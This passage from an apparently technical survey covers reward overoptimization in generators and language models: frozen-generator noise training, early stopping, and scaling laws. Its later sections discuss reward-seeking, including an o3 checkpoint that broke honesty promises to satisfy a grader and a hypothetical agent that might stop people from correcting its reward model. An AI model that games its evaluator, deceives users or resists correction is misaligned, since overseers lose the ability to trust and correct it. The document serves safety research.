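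ReNO, an earlier method, helps separate the effect of sharing weights from that of freezing the generator, because it optimizes the noise for each image separately. It follows the reward gradient, much as an attacker would, but also penalizes unlikely noise. With one-step SANA-Sprint, ReNO scored 0.81 on GenEval, compared with 0.75 for learned noise. Even without shared weights to constrain the search, it improved a benchmark that it did not optimize. For these rewards, the frozen generator and the noise penalty were evidently enough to keep the search useful.

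### Frozen generators across penalty strengths

Shin and colleagues' method, noise policy optimization (NPO), uses only the evaluator's scores, not its gradient. They compared it with Flow-GRPO, a score-function method that fine-tunes the generator directly. A difference in parameter count can't explain the results, because they chose the LoRA rank so that both methods trained nearly the same number of parameters (14.43 million for NPO and 14.45 million for Flow-GRPO on SANA-Sprint).

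The table shows results for four-step SANA-Sprint. Compressibility is the negative of the file size, so values closer to zero mean smaller files. ImageReward measures how well an image fits its prompt, and neither method used it in training.

| Trained reward | Method | Reward | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | Original | 6.18 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Aesthetic score | Flow-GRPO | 6.67 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
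| Aesthetic score | NPO | 6.54 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Compressibility | Original | −0.515 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Compressibility | Flow-GRPO | −0.111 | −2.00 | 0.11 |
| Compressibility | NPO | −0.185 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

NPO's rewards were a little lower than Flow-GRPO's, so some of its better quality could come from less optimization. Shin and colleagues addressed this for the aesthetic score by varying the penalty for both methods, over a thousandfold range for Flow-GRPO. NPO had the better trade-off between reward and quality throughout. They found the same on a protein task. Stronger penalties on NPO made reward gains slower and smaller but kept the outputs closer to the original model's.

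The difference was most obvious in text. Shin and colleagues trained a small-step language generator to write about science, with a classifier's confidence that the text was about science as the reward. Flow-GRPO raised the average reward from 0.13 to 0.59, but some of its outputs were 1,024 full stops in a row. NPO reached 0.94 and still used a normal variety of words. The frozen generator can't easily produce a page of full stops, so NPO can gain little from a classifier error that rewards such a page.

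Kim and colleagues' method, LeNO, also uses only scores. It adds a random correction to the noise and then rescales the result to the noise's original length, so training can change the direction of the noise but can't make it unusually long or short. This allows an exact upper limit on the KL divergence. At their image settings, the limit is 1.125 times the average squared length of the correction network's output.

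They varied the penalty weight while training SDXL-Turbo, a one-step image generator, on ImageReward.

| Penalty weight | Gain in ImageReward | Share of images improved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.189 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 0.143 | 68% |
| 1 | 0.011 | 59% |

The weak penalty gave a higher reward than no penalty, so it seems to have helped the optimization as well as restraining it. In separate runs on three rewards, each model also improved on the two it had not trained on, and diversity never fell below 97% of the original. These measurements show little exploitation early in training, but they stop at 800 steps and don't show what would happen with longer training.

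### Exploits within the frozen generator's range

Even when frozen, SANA-Sprint can make plain images with little detail, which compress well. In the compressibility experiments, NPO found noise that produces such images, so prompt alignment fell by about two thirds and diversity by half. Flow-GRPO caused the same kind of damage, but much more of it. File size is an exact measure, so the damage did not come from an error in a learned evaluator. A learned evaluator that wrongly preferred plain images would give NPO the same incentive.

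A frozen generator also doesn't guarantee variety. It can make any one of its images every time if the noise network always chooses similar noise. In the protein task, the reward favoured a mix of structural elements within each protein. NPO raised this reward far more than Flow-GRPO did, but the average similarity between two generated proteins rose from 0.35 to 0.57. The share of proteins that some amino-acid sequence could plausibly form fell from 44% to 30% with NPO, with large differences between runs, and to zero with Flow-GRPO.

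Evaluators can also misjudge ordinary outputs. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), Song, Shu and colleagues searched the noise inputs of a frozen image generator for pictures that a classifier would mislabel. They found pictures that people recognized correctly but that fooled classifiers with strong defences against small pixel changes. A frozen generator rules out pixel patterns that it never makes, but it doesn't prevent these errors.

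Shin and colleagues expect learned noise to become more useful as pretrained generators improve, because better generators will be able to produce more high-reward outputs. Better generators will also be able to produce more of the realistic pictures that the evaluator overrates, and a generator that can produce any picture a person might ask for can produce all of them.

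## Stopping training early

Even a frozen generator can produce some exploits, but training can stop before it finds them. Developers save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, and can release one from before the true reward began to fall. Stopping early leaves the optimum unchanged, so it doesn't block any exploit. It helps only if training improves the outputs before it exploits the evaluator and developers can tell when the improvement ends.

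### Real gains first, exploits later

Early in training, the true reward often accounts for a large share of the evaluator's gradient, because the policy still has obvious flaws that the evaluator scores correctly. As training fixes these flaws, the evaluator's error accounts for more of the gradient.

Suppose an output has two coordinates, both starting at 0. The first, $x$, measures real quality. The second, $z$, measures a quirk that raises the evaluator's score although people dislike it:

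$$\hat Q=x-\tfrac{x^2}{2}+0.2z,\qquad R=x-\tfrac{x^2}{2}-z^2.$$

The score's slope is $1-x$ along $x$ and 0.2 along $z$, so at the start it is five times as steep towards real improvement. With steps of 0.01, gradient ascent gives $x_t=1-0.99^t$ and $z_t=0.002t$. The real gain levels off, the exploit keeps growing, and the true reward after $t$ steps is

$$R_t=\tfrac12\big(1-0.99^{2t}\big)-(0.002t)^2.$$

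| Step | Real gain | Harm from the exploit | True reward | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0.347 | 0.014 | 0.333 | 0.371 |
| 118 | 0.453 | 0.056 | 0.398 | 0.501 |
| 236 | 0.496 | 0.223 | 0.273 | 0.590 |
| 472 | 0.500 | 0.891 | −0.391 | 0.689 |

The best stopping point is step 118. Stopping at step 59, half as many, loses 16% of the best true reward, and stopping at step 236, twice as many, loses 31%. From about step 354, three times as many, the trained policy is worse than the original.

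The score rises throughout, so it doesn't show when the true reward begins to fall. When that happens, at step 118, the score's slope is 0.31 along $x$ and 0.2 along $z$, so the gradient still points mostly towards real improvement.

With some evaluators, training lowers quality almost from the start. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) compares several rewards for fine-tuning a video generator. With PickScore, an image preference model, quality soon dropped far below the original model's. With VideoAlign, a reward model for video, quality improved at first and then gradually declined. Stopping early could therefore have preserved a gain with VideoAlign, but little or none with PickScore.

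### Measured curves from language models

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall come from language models and score-function training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a policy against the smaller models with PPO and, separately, with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

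They plotted the true reward against $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. A larger $\beta$ makes the true reward start to fall sooner. For best-of-$n$, Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and confirmed its predictions up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger reward models had smaller $\beta$. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

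In the formula for reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where it equals $\beta d^*$. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ was roughly proportional to the number of steps. Stopping at half the best number of steps would therefore keep about 85% of the best gain, and stopping at twice that number would keep about 61%, much as in the two-coordinate example. At about 2.7 times the best number, the gain would be gone.

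Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of a KL penalty. At a given distance from the initial policy, penalized policies got higher scores from the evaluator but no higher true reward. The penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve of true reward against distance, so the researchers likened its effect to early stopping. They warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

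The two-coordinate example shows why early stopping and a penalty are similar remedies. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(x^2+z^2)$, training settles at $x=1/(1+\lambda)$ and $z=0.2/\lambda$. Setting $\lambda=1/(0.01t)$ gives the same $z$ as stopping at step $t$. The best penalty reaches a true reward of 0.34, compared with 0.40 for stopping at the best step, because the penalty also reduces $x$. But the penalized policy stays at 0.34 however long training continues, so developers don't have to stop before the true reward starts to fall.

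### What later research changes

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. True reward was measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the rise and fall of true reward is better established than the formula's logarithm.

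Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move when its reward model was trained on $M$ comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. They proved that a policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$ can gain no more than

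$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Doubling the number of comparisons adds about 0.7 nats to the budget. Aouad and colleagues tested this law using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, but they used best-of-$n$ sampling and a method that reweights the reference policy, not gradient training. Their theory treats an answer that nobody has compared as average in expectation, so it leaves out exploits that are far worse than average.

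In experiments with reference resets, Ackermann and colleagues found that the true reward depended on the path training took as well as on distance, which challenges the claim that distance alone determines it.

The KL divergence at which PPO peaked is also a poor guide to where pathwise training will peak. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. They also pointed out that a tiny but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially with little KL divergence. Following the evaluator's gradient is a way to find such changes, so a pathwise policy might peak at a much lower KL divergence.

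### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a rule for when to stop training. The rule requires only a limit on how much the true reward and the evaluator's reward can differ, so the true reward doesn't have to be measured during training.

They consider problems with finitely many states and actions, and describe a policy by its occupancy measure $\eta$, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The return is then a weighted sum of the rewards, $J=\eta\cdot R$. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and $\theta$ is an upper limit on the angle between the evaluator's direction and the true one. The rule stops at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

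$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\|}<\sin(\theta)\,\|MR_1\|.$$

$R_1$ is the evaluator's reward and $J_1$ is the return it assigns. $M$ removes the part of the reward that no policy can affect. The left side is the gain in the evaluator's return per unit of movement, and $\|MR_1\|$ is the largest gain possible in any direction. If the next move makes an angle $\varphi$ with the evaluator's direction, the left side equals $\cos(\varphi)\,\|MR_1\|$. The true direction may lie up to $\theta$ further from the move. The move might therefore lower the true return if $\varphi+\theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, which is equivalent to $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$. With $\theta=30°$, training stops once the gain per unit of movement falls below half its maximum.

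The angle $\varphi$ grows during training because action frequencies can't fall below zero. At first the policy can move straight along the evaluator's direction, but eventually some action's frequency reaches zero, and the policy has to turn and move along that boundary.

Up to the stopping point, no true reward within the angle $\theta$ can decrease. If the gain per unit of movement also falls steadily during training, the rule picks the checkpoint with the best worst-case return. Without that second condition, it may stop at a worse point, but the true return still doesn't decrease. The guarantee disappears if the real angle is larger than $\theta$. (The inequality in the paper's pseudocode appears to be reversed, but the theorem and its corollary give the rule as above.)

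Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated problems such as grid worlds, with randomly generated rewards in place of learned evaluators. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, ordinary training raised the true return and then lowered it. The stopping rule prevented the drop every time. But it stopped many runs that would have kept improving, and on average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type of problem.

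For an image generator, the occupancy measure would need an entry for every possible image, so developers could not calculate it. The angle would also be hard to interpret because it gives every image equal weight. Almost all possible images look like random noise, so the angle would mostly measure how well the evaluator scores noise.

### Shrinking the weights after training

Clark and colleagues compared early stopping in DRaFT with a KL penalty and with LoRA scaling, which multiplies the finished model's LoRA weights by a constant below 1. They trained on HPSv2 and judged the results with PickScore. For early stopping, they evaluated checkpoints from throughout the run. LoRA scaling worked better than early stopping or the KL penalty.

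Scaling down the LoRA weights after training resembles stopping training early. These weights contain everything that fine-tuning changed, so multiplying them by 0 restores the pretrained model and multiplying them by 1 keeps the fine-tuned model. As the factor increased from 0 to 1, the images changed smoothly from the pretrained model's style to the fine-tuned model's. Developers can use a different factor for each image.

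However, early stopping selects a model on the path that training took, while scaling selects one on the straight line between the path's ends. If the path is straight, the available models are the same. In the two-coordinate example, the path curves because training first improves $x$ and then mostly increases $z$. Scaling the policy from step 236 by 0.72 raises its true reward from 0.27 to 0.32, still below the 0.40 from stopping at step 118. For the policy from step 472, the best scaling factor gives a true reward of only 0.18.

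Scaling does better than stopping early if the exploit comes first. Suppose $z$ jumps to 0.5 at the start and stays there while $x$ slowly rises to 1. Every checkpoint then contains the whole exploit, and the best one, the last, has a true reward of 0.25. Multiplying both its coordinates by two thirds raises the true reward to 0.33. Clark and colleagues' result might have a similar cause. HPSv2 generally encourages more colourful and less photorealistic images, and a generator might learn such a style early. Their learning rate also fell to a tenth of its initial value over the run, so the early checkpoints may have been noisier than the final model.

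The ranking of the three methods depends on PickScore. HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned versions of the same image-recognition network, OpenCLIP-H. If that network responds to a texture as if it were detail, both reward models may overrate it. The score from PickScore would then keep rising as the exploit grew, and a developer who relied on it would stop training too late or scale too little.

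The two models give different scores to much of what training changes. Training on PickScore with DRaFT-LV raised the HPSv2 benchmark score only to 0.2870, a gain about a fifth as large as that from training on HPSv2. The other four fifths may include HPSv2's errors, but also good qualities that PickScore scores too low. The fifth that both kinds of training produce may be real improvement or a flaw the two models share. Gao and colleagues acknowledged the same difficulty in their experiments, where the reward model that supplied the labels and those trained on them could have correlated errors.

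### Detecting the turn

A held-out evaluator, one whose score training does not optimize, can still be useful when it has flaws, because choosing the best of 20 checkpoints by its score exploits its errors far less than thousands of gradient steps would. But most reward models score images one at a time, so they can't detect when a generator has started producing near copies of one good picture. Kang and colleagues therefore track this "diversity collapse" separately from "semantic collapse", in which the images lose their recognizable content.

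Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, used FID, the statistical comparison with real images, to choose checkpoints. Their method, LaSRO, trains a differentiable substitute for a reward and follows its gradient while refitting the substitute to new images. They measured FID and the target reward, ImageReward, every 1,000 steps up to 5,000 and reported the checkpoint with the lowest FID, where ImageReward had risen from 0.781 to 0.998.

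FID gives a stopping signal that doesn't come from the reward model, but it needs suitable reference images and doesn't measure whether generated images match their prompts. A generator that drew excellent pictures of the wrong subjects could have a good FID. Jia and colleagues note that FID doesn't always match human judgement, and they also inspected images when choosing the learning rates.

A stopping point that works for one run may not work for the next. *ReDiF* (2025), which trains fast image generators with PPO, reports that the start of overoptimization depends on more than the reward. Its method therefore sets the length of training separately for each type of generator, using held-out FID. *SimHack* (2026) analyses 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding tasks and finds that the onset of reward hacking depends on the model's initial tendency to hack, the training recipe and chance.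 Its simulator predicts the distribution of onset times before a run starts, and training changes guided by these predictions delayed the onset by 96.6%.

Other research looks for warning signs in the reward model itself. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for language to discard information that doesn't help it predict preferences. In the reward model's internal representation, reward-hacked answers lay far from ordinary answers, meaning those the language model gave before reinforcement learning. The researchers measured this with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if ordinary answers vary little in that direction. An answer is an outlier if fewer than, for example, 1% of ordinary answers would lie that far out.

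The share of outliers rises as reward hacking gets worse, so developers can stop training when it starts to climb. In a test on Llama2-7B with GPT-4 as the judge, Miao and colleagues found that stopping this way beat training on a standard reward model, with or without a KL penalty. This method needs no new human labels, but it measures how unfamiliar answers are rather than how good they are. It might therefore count an unusually good answer as an outlier, and it would miss an exploit that resembles ordinary answers.

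*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that people tend to like generated images less where the reward is sharper, meaning small changes to the image can lower the reward more. Sharpness had a correlation with human preference of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. Rising sharpness might therefore be a sign of exploitation during pathwise training, when the evaluator's gradient is already available. Monitoring sharpness would miss broad exploits, where the score is high but changes little when the image changes slightly.

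### How often to check

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the timing of checks in a simulator of a shared computing platform. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, the held-out score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. The other runs kept improving. EvalStop ends a run after two consecutive drops in the held-out score and keeps the best checkpoint.

| Stopping rule | Hacking runs detected | Healthy runs stopped |
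|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive drops in the held-out score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point, 50% or 65% of the way through | 100% | 64.5% |

Checking every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computing time, while checking every 30% saved less than 1%, because a run that peaks at 65% is nearly over before two later checks can show a decline. Zhang and colleagues designed the simulated scores to fall after the peak, so the high detection rate depends on the assumption that a real held-out score also falls when exploitation begins.

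Late detection wastes computing time, but it doesn't harm the released policy if developers have saved a good checkpoint. They can also test all the checkpoints after the run. How close they get to the peak then depends on how often they saved and how accurately they can rank the checkpoints.

Pathwise training leaves fewer steps in which to stop early. In the two-coordinate example, making each update ten times as large moves the best stopping point from step 118 to step 12. By step 25, the true reward has fallen by more than a third. Clark and colleagues' small-scale runs lasted 2,000 steps, so saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, as in Jia and colleagues' comparison, would yield only two checkpoints. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) describes checking much more often, measuring the target reward every 10 steps and taking the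 first checkpoint that reaches a set threshold. This limits how far optimization goes, but it can't detect a decline in quality because the threshold applies to the reward being optimized.

Human checks are the hardest to fit into training. The small-scale DRaFT runs took about an hour and a half on four TPU chips. At four seconds per comparison, within the range Christiano and colleagues reported for short video clips, one person would need 33 minutes to make 500 comparisons for one checkpoint and 11 hours for 20 checkpoints. Even with 500 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so people could easily miss the start of a slow decline. Developers could save time by using automatic signals to pick a few checkpoints for people to compare, but if those signals also overrate an exploit, it could be present in every checkpoint people see.

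## Whether the trained policy itself looks for the evaluator's flaws

Stopping training ends the search for high scores only if the training process was doing the searching. In pathwise training, the gradient plays the attacker's role by determining how the weights change to raise the score. The finished policy may simply produce the outputs that past updates trained into it, or it may contain some model of the evaluator and choose its outputs for the scores they will get. The two kinds of policy can behave identically during training, but they behave differently when the evaluator changes.

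In the first section's example, 1,000 updates moved a policy's output from 0 to 10 because the evaluator wrongly gave higher numbers higher scores. Suppose the developer installs an accurate evaluator but stops updating the policy. The policy still produces 10, which now scores −8. A policy that chose its output to get the highest score, and had information about the new evaluator, would switch to 1.

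Clark and colleagues' image generator would also fail to switch, because its inputs are a prompt and random noise, which carry no information about the evaluator. After collapsing onto one picture under the aesthetic predictor, it would have kept making that picture under any other scoring rule. Its weights do hold information about the predictor's flaws, much as Baluja and Fischer's networks store a way of turning any image into an adversarial one, but the search that produced this information took place during training.

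### Turner's argument

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) is the best-known statement of the view that trained policies will mostly not aim at their reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward.

Suppose people reward a robot for putting trash in a bin. Each reward strengthens the computations in the network that led to the action, probably something like recognizing trash and grasping it. It strengthens computations about reward only if the network already has them and they help produce the action.

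Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent is rewarded exactly when it reaches the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for spreading their genes without making this their main aim.

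Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning converges to a reward-maximizing policy, but they assume far more exploration than a real agent would do. An agent that never presses its reward button is never reinforced for pressing it. Turner adds that an intelligent agent would avoid the button on purpose, because pressing it would train away the agent's concern for trash.

A note added in September 2023 limits Turner's argument to model-free policy gradients and gives PPO and REINFORCE as examples. Both use the score-function gradient, and some steps of the argument depend on how score-function methods learn. DDPG doesn't use that gradient, but it is also model-free, so the note's wording arguably covers it.

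### The same steps with the evaluator's gradient

Turner's reply about selection also applies to pathwise training. If two policies produce the same outputs, and those outputs respond the same way to changes in the weights, the policies get the same update, whatever computation produced the outputs. The gradient contains detailed information about the evaluator, but the formula doesn't specifically reward a policy for representing the evaluator.

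The claim about strengthening existing behaviour is more dependent on the method. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this process in small language models trained with GRPO, a score-function method, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each output $x$ by a factor $w(x)$ that averages 1, and let $s(x)$ measure some trait of the output. The average level of the trait, $T$, then changes by

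$$\Delta T=\mathbb E_\pi[w\,s]-\mathbb E_\pi[s]=\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(w,s).$$

For example, if 1% of answers mention the grader and the update makes those answers 1.5 times as likely on average, their share rises to 1.5%. If no answer mentions the grader, the covariance is zero and the share can't change. Similarly, in the GRPO experiments, a trait that no output displayed couldn't spread or decline, even if it was correlated with the reward.

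A pathwise update leaves the probability of each noise sample $\epsilon$ unchanged and moves the output that the sample produces. For a small movement $\Delta x$ and a smooth trait, the change is

$$\Delta T\approx\mathbb E_\epsilon\big[\nabla s(x)\cdot\Delta x\big].$$

The evaluator's slope toward a trait can be positive even if no output has the trait yet. The policy that climbed from 0 to 10 had never produced a number above 1 before the evaluator's slope moved it past 1. Reweighting the outputs of a policy that always produced 0 would have left it at 0.

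The contrast is less sharp for policies with Gaussian noise, because a score-function update also shifts their mean towards untried outputs and on average equals the pathwise update. But the direction of the score-function update is computed from the scores of outputs that the policy sampled. If an exploit is isolated and has a probability of one in a billion, a run of a million samples has a 0.1% chance of including it.

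Keeping a reward button out of reach protects less when the evaluator's gradient points towards the equivalent of pressing it. Turner's point about exploration still applies to distant exploits, because a pathwise update follows only the local gradient. This is why DDPG missed the higher bump in Nachum and colleagues' experiment.

The point is weaker still for algorithms that train a critic. Turner illustrates the convergence theorems partly with value iteration, which carries the value of a distant reward back, state by state, until it changes what the agent does now. A critic with bootstrapped targets does something similar with the transitions in its memory, so a single accidental visit to a faulty high reward can affect many updates. The actor can also move towards an untried action that the critic overrates, even though no reward has reinforced that action.

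Turner's last step, about an agent that protects its own values, does not apply to an image generator or a simple robot controller, because neither reasons about its training. An agent that did reason about its training might avoid reinforcing an action under score-function training by never sampling it, but under pathwise training the evaluator's slope at the agent's current action could still move the agent towards the avoided action.

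Turner advises against looking for objectives that are safe to maximize, arguing that trained agents won't maximize them. That advice would be risky for pathwise training. The image generator that collapsed didn't need to value its score, because the updates pushed the score up from outside. PPO has the same problem, as the language models in Gao and colleagues' experiments show. Even if Turner is right about what these policies value, their scores may not remain accurate.

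### Systems that search for a high score

Some deployed systems still use the evaluator to search for outputs that score well. BCQ uses its critic to choose each action, and ReNO uses a reward model's gradient to choose the noise for each image. Replacing the evaluator would change these systems' outputs without any update to a policy's weights.

The danger grows with the number of options. Suppose an agent's only aim is to find the plan that a learned grader rates highest. If it plans 20 steps ahead with 10 choices at each step, there are $10^{20}$ possible plans. If the grader badly overrates one in a trillion, 100 million plans are overrated, and each is a success by the agent's own standard. The developer then has to make the grader robust against an agent that is looking for the grader's mistakes.

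One proposed solution is to train an agent that cares about the goal itself. An agent that wants diamonds may still use a grader to compare plans, but it has a reason to avoid plans that merely fool the grader, because they yield no diamonds. Similarly, a person choosing the most enjoyable of five plans for the afternoon uses an internal grader, but they aren't looking for a plan that only sounds enjoyable and would gain nothing from finding one.

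However, the agent's goal also has to come from training, which can go wrong. If the trainers mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for it, the agent may come to value such pictures. It may also learn to value pretty, transparent rocks in general and produce large amounts of quartz. The agent would not see this as fooling anyone, but from the developer's point of view it is optimizing hard for an error, which now lies in the agent's values instead of in a separate grader.

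The case for direct goals therefore rests on the claim that an error in a goal does less damage than an equally large error in a grader. This is plausible for some errors. A person who loves someone imperfectly still acts well most of the time, while one severe mistake in the grader is enough to mislead a search over every possible plan. But a grader can also be good enough for a given search, especially if the agent considers only a few plans and the developer keeps updating the grader. With either design, developers still need to ask how large the errors are and how hard the system searches.

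Most pathwise-trained policies do not compare plans, so it hardly makes sense to ask whether they pursue the goal or the evaluator's grade. The search pressure on them came from the number and direction of the training updates.

### Main systems and vulnerable helpers

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, doubts that evaluators will be good enough. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from helpers, such as reward models, which are used to train or check it. FAR.AI worries that the main system will exploit a helper's flaws and become misaligned as a result.

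FAR.AI's researchers judge this risk by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. In their subjective ratings, training on a learned reward model is medium for ability, high for incentive and high for overall risk, while imitation learning, where the model only has to match examples, is low for incentive. These ratings don't require the finished policy to have any intentions, since the researchers note that in practice the adversary may be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent).

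Their account of ability shows why it helps to consider the training process and the trained policy separately. An attacker is more dangerous with full access to a helper's weights than with only the ability to query it, and more dangerous with queries than with only a general idea of how it works. Pathwise training differentiates the evaluator, so the training process has the most powerful kind of access. The trained policy usually has none and relies on what the updates stored in its own weights. An agent that could later read the evaluator's weights would have both the stored information and the access.

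FAR.AI's researchers also doubt that better models will be free of such flaws. They trained an adversary against the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. Go programs learn by playing against opponents that try to beat them, so one might have expected them to be unusually hard to exploit.

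A reasonable reply is that training doesn't need a reward model that withstands unlimited optimization. Each batch of human judgements only has to support a little more optimization before people judge the new outputs. The developer keeps the policy at the end, so the reward model's remaining flaws don't matter if they never misdirected the policy's training.

In the first section's example, the policy can be limited to moving 0.5 past the outputs people have judged. It then stops at 1.5, where the true reward is 0.5, instead of continuing to 10. New judgements at 1.5 reveal that the true reward has declined, and if the reward model is flexible enough to fit them, further training moves the policy back to 1.

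The reply is weaker if each step requires more judgements than people can supply. FAR.AI's researchers warn that the main system may exploit flaws in the reward model faster than people can correct them, or may learn to trick the people as well. Both problems could get worse when training teaches a model new skills, which takes many more updates than drawing out skills it already has.

The reply also assumes that the policy changes gradually, as it does under gradient training if the developer keeps the updates small. But an agent that plans could work out from its knowledge of the world that some untried course of action would get a very high score, and take it in one step. People would see the exploit only after it had happened. If the agent also expected them to correct the reward model, it might have a reason to stop them. The generators and robot controllers in the pathwise experiments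 lack the abilities this would require.

### Evidence of reward-seeking in language models

Language models can represent their evaluators, since they were trained on text about reinforcement learning and can reason in words about what a grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ability affects the models' behavior. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is stricter than Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which doesn't require the model to represent the reward. The collapsed image generator arguably meets Turner's definition, because it reliably produced a high-scoring picture in place of the one requested, but it is not a reward-seeker.

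Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour. They used documents because the model might have disbelieved preferences stated in the prompt or recognized a test.

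They applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
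| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended far more on what it believed about the grader. A second test used harmless coding-style preferences, such as double quotes, in 14 coding evaluations. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the model had not merely become more responsive to documents in general.

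Training on reward hacking had a similar effect. The average shift in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version other researchers had trained to reward-hack.

It is unclear how common this development is. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The different model or training run could explain this, so the result doesn't refute the findings on o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

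Other researchers are trying to predict when a trained policy will look for the evaluator's flaws. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when the training tasks are more varied. In this model, with enough variety, reasoning about reward dominates by the end of training even if it is very rare at first. Turner had raised the related possibility that solving mazes and writing sonnets might both reinforce thoughts about reward, while each task's own skills are reinforced only on that task.

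Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the paper tests it on several reinforcement learning setups. To apply it to pathwise training, researchers would have to account for how outputs move as well as how their probabilities change.

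None of this evidence comes from a policy trained with gradients through its evaluator. The o3 model writes discrete tokens, so its training almost certainly used score-function updates, as the GRPO experiments did. At most, the selection effect carries over directly. With either kind of gradient, every prompt reinforces a change that raises the score on all prompts. That change could be a habit of reasoning about the grader in a language model, but in an image generator it is more likely to be a style that the reward model overrates everywhere.

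A test like Højmark and colleagues' would also need a different form for image generators and robots, because their policies have no beliefs for documents to change. If a policy received a description of its evaluator as an input, developers could change the description and see whether the outputs changed to match. If an ordinary feedforward policy has no such input, its weights fix its response to each state and noise sample, so it cannot adapt to a new evaluator until training resumes.

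### What an aim would add to the attack

The comparison with adversarial examples doesn't depend on whether the policy has an aim. An adversarial image fools a classifier because an optimizer arranged its pixels, which have no aim themselves. A pathwise-trained policy can likewise exploit many of the evaluator's flaws without containing anything that looks for them, so evidence that it isn't reward-seeking does little to show whether its high scores reflect good performance.

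After training, a policy that merely stores exploits keeps producing them even if they stop working, whereas an attacker whose image stops working can compute another. Developers can sample the policy's exploits, and a corrected evaluator will give them low scores. A reward-seeking policy could change its behaviour as soon as it learned of the correction, and could behave well whenever it believed that the evaluator was accurate. As Højmark and colleagues point out, good results in an alignment test would then not distinguish a reward-seeking policy from one that does what its developers intend.
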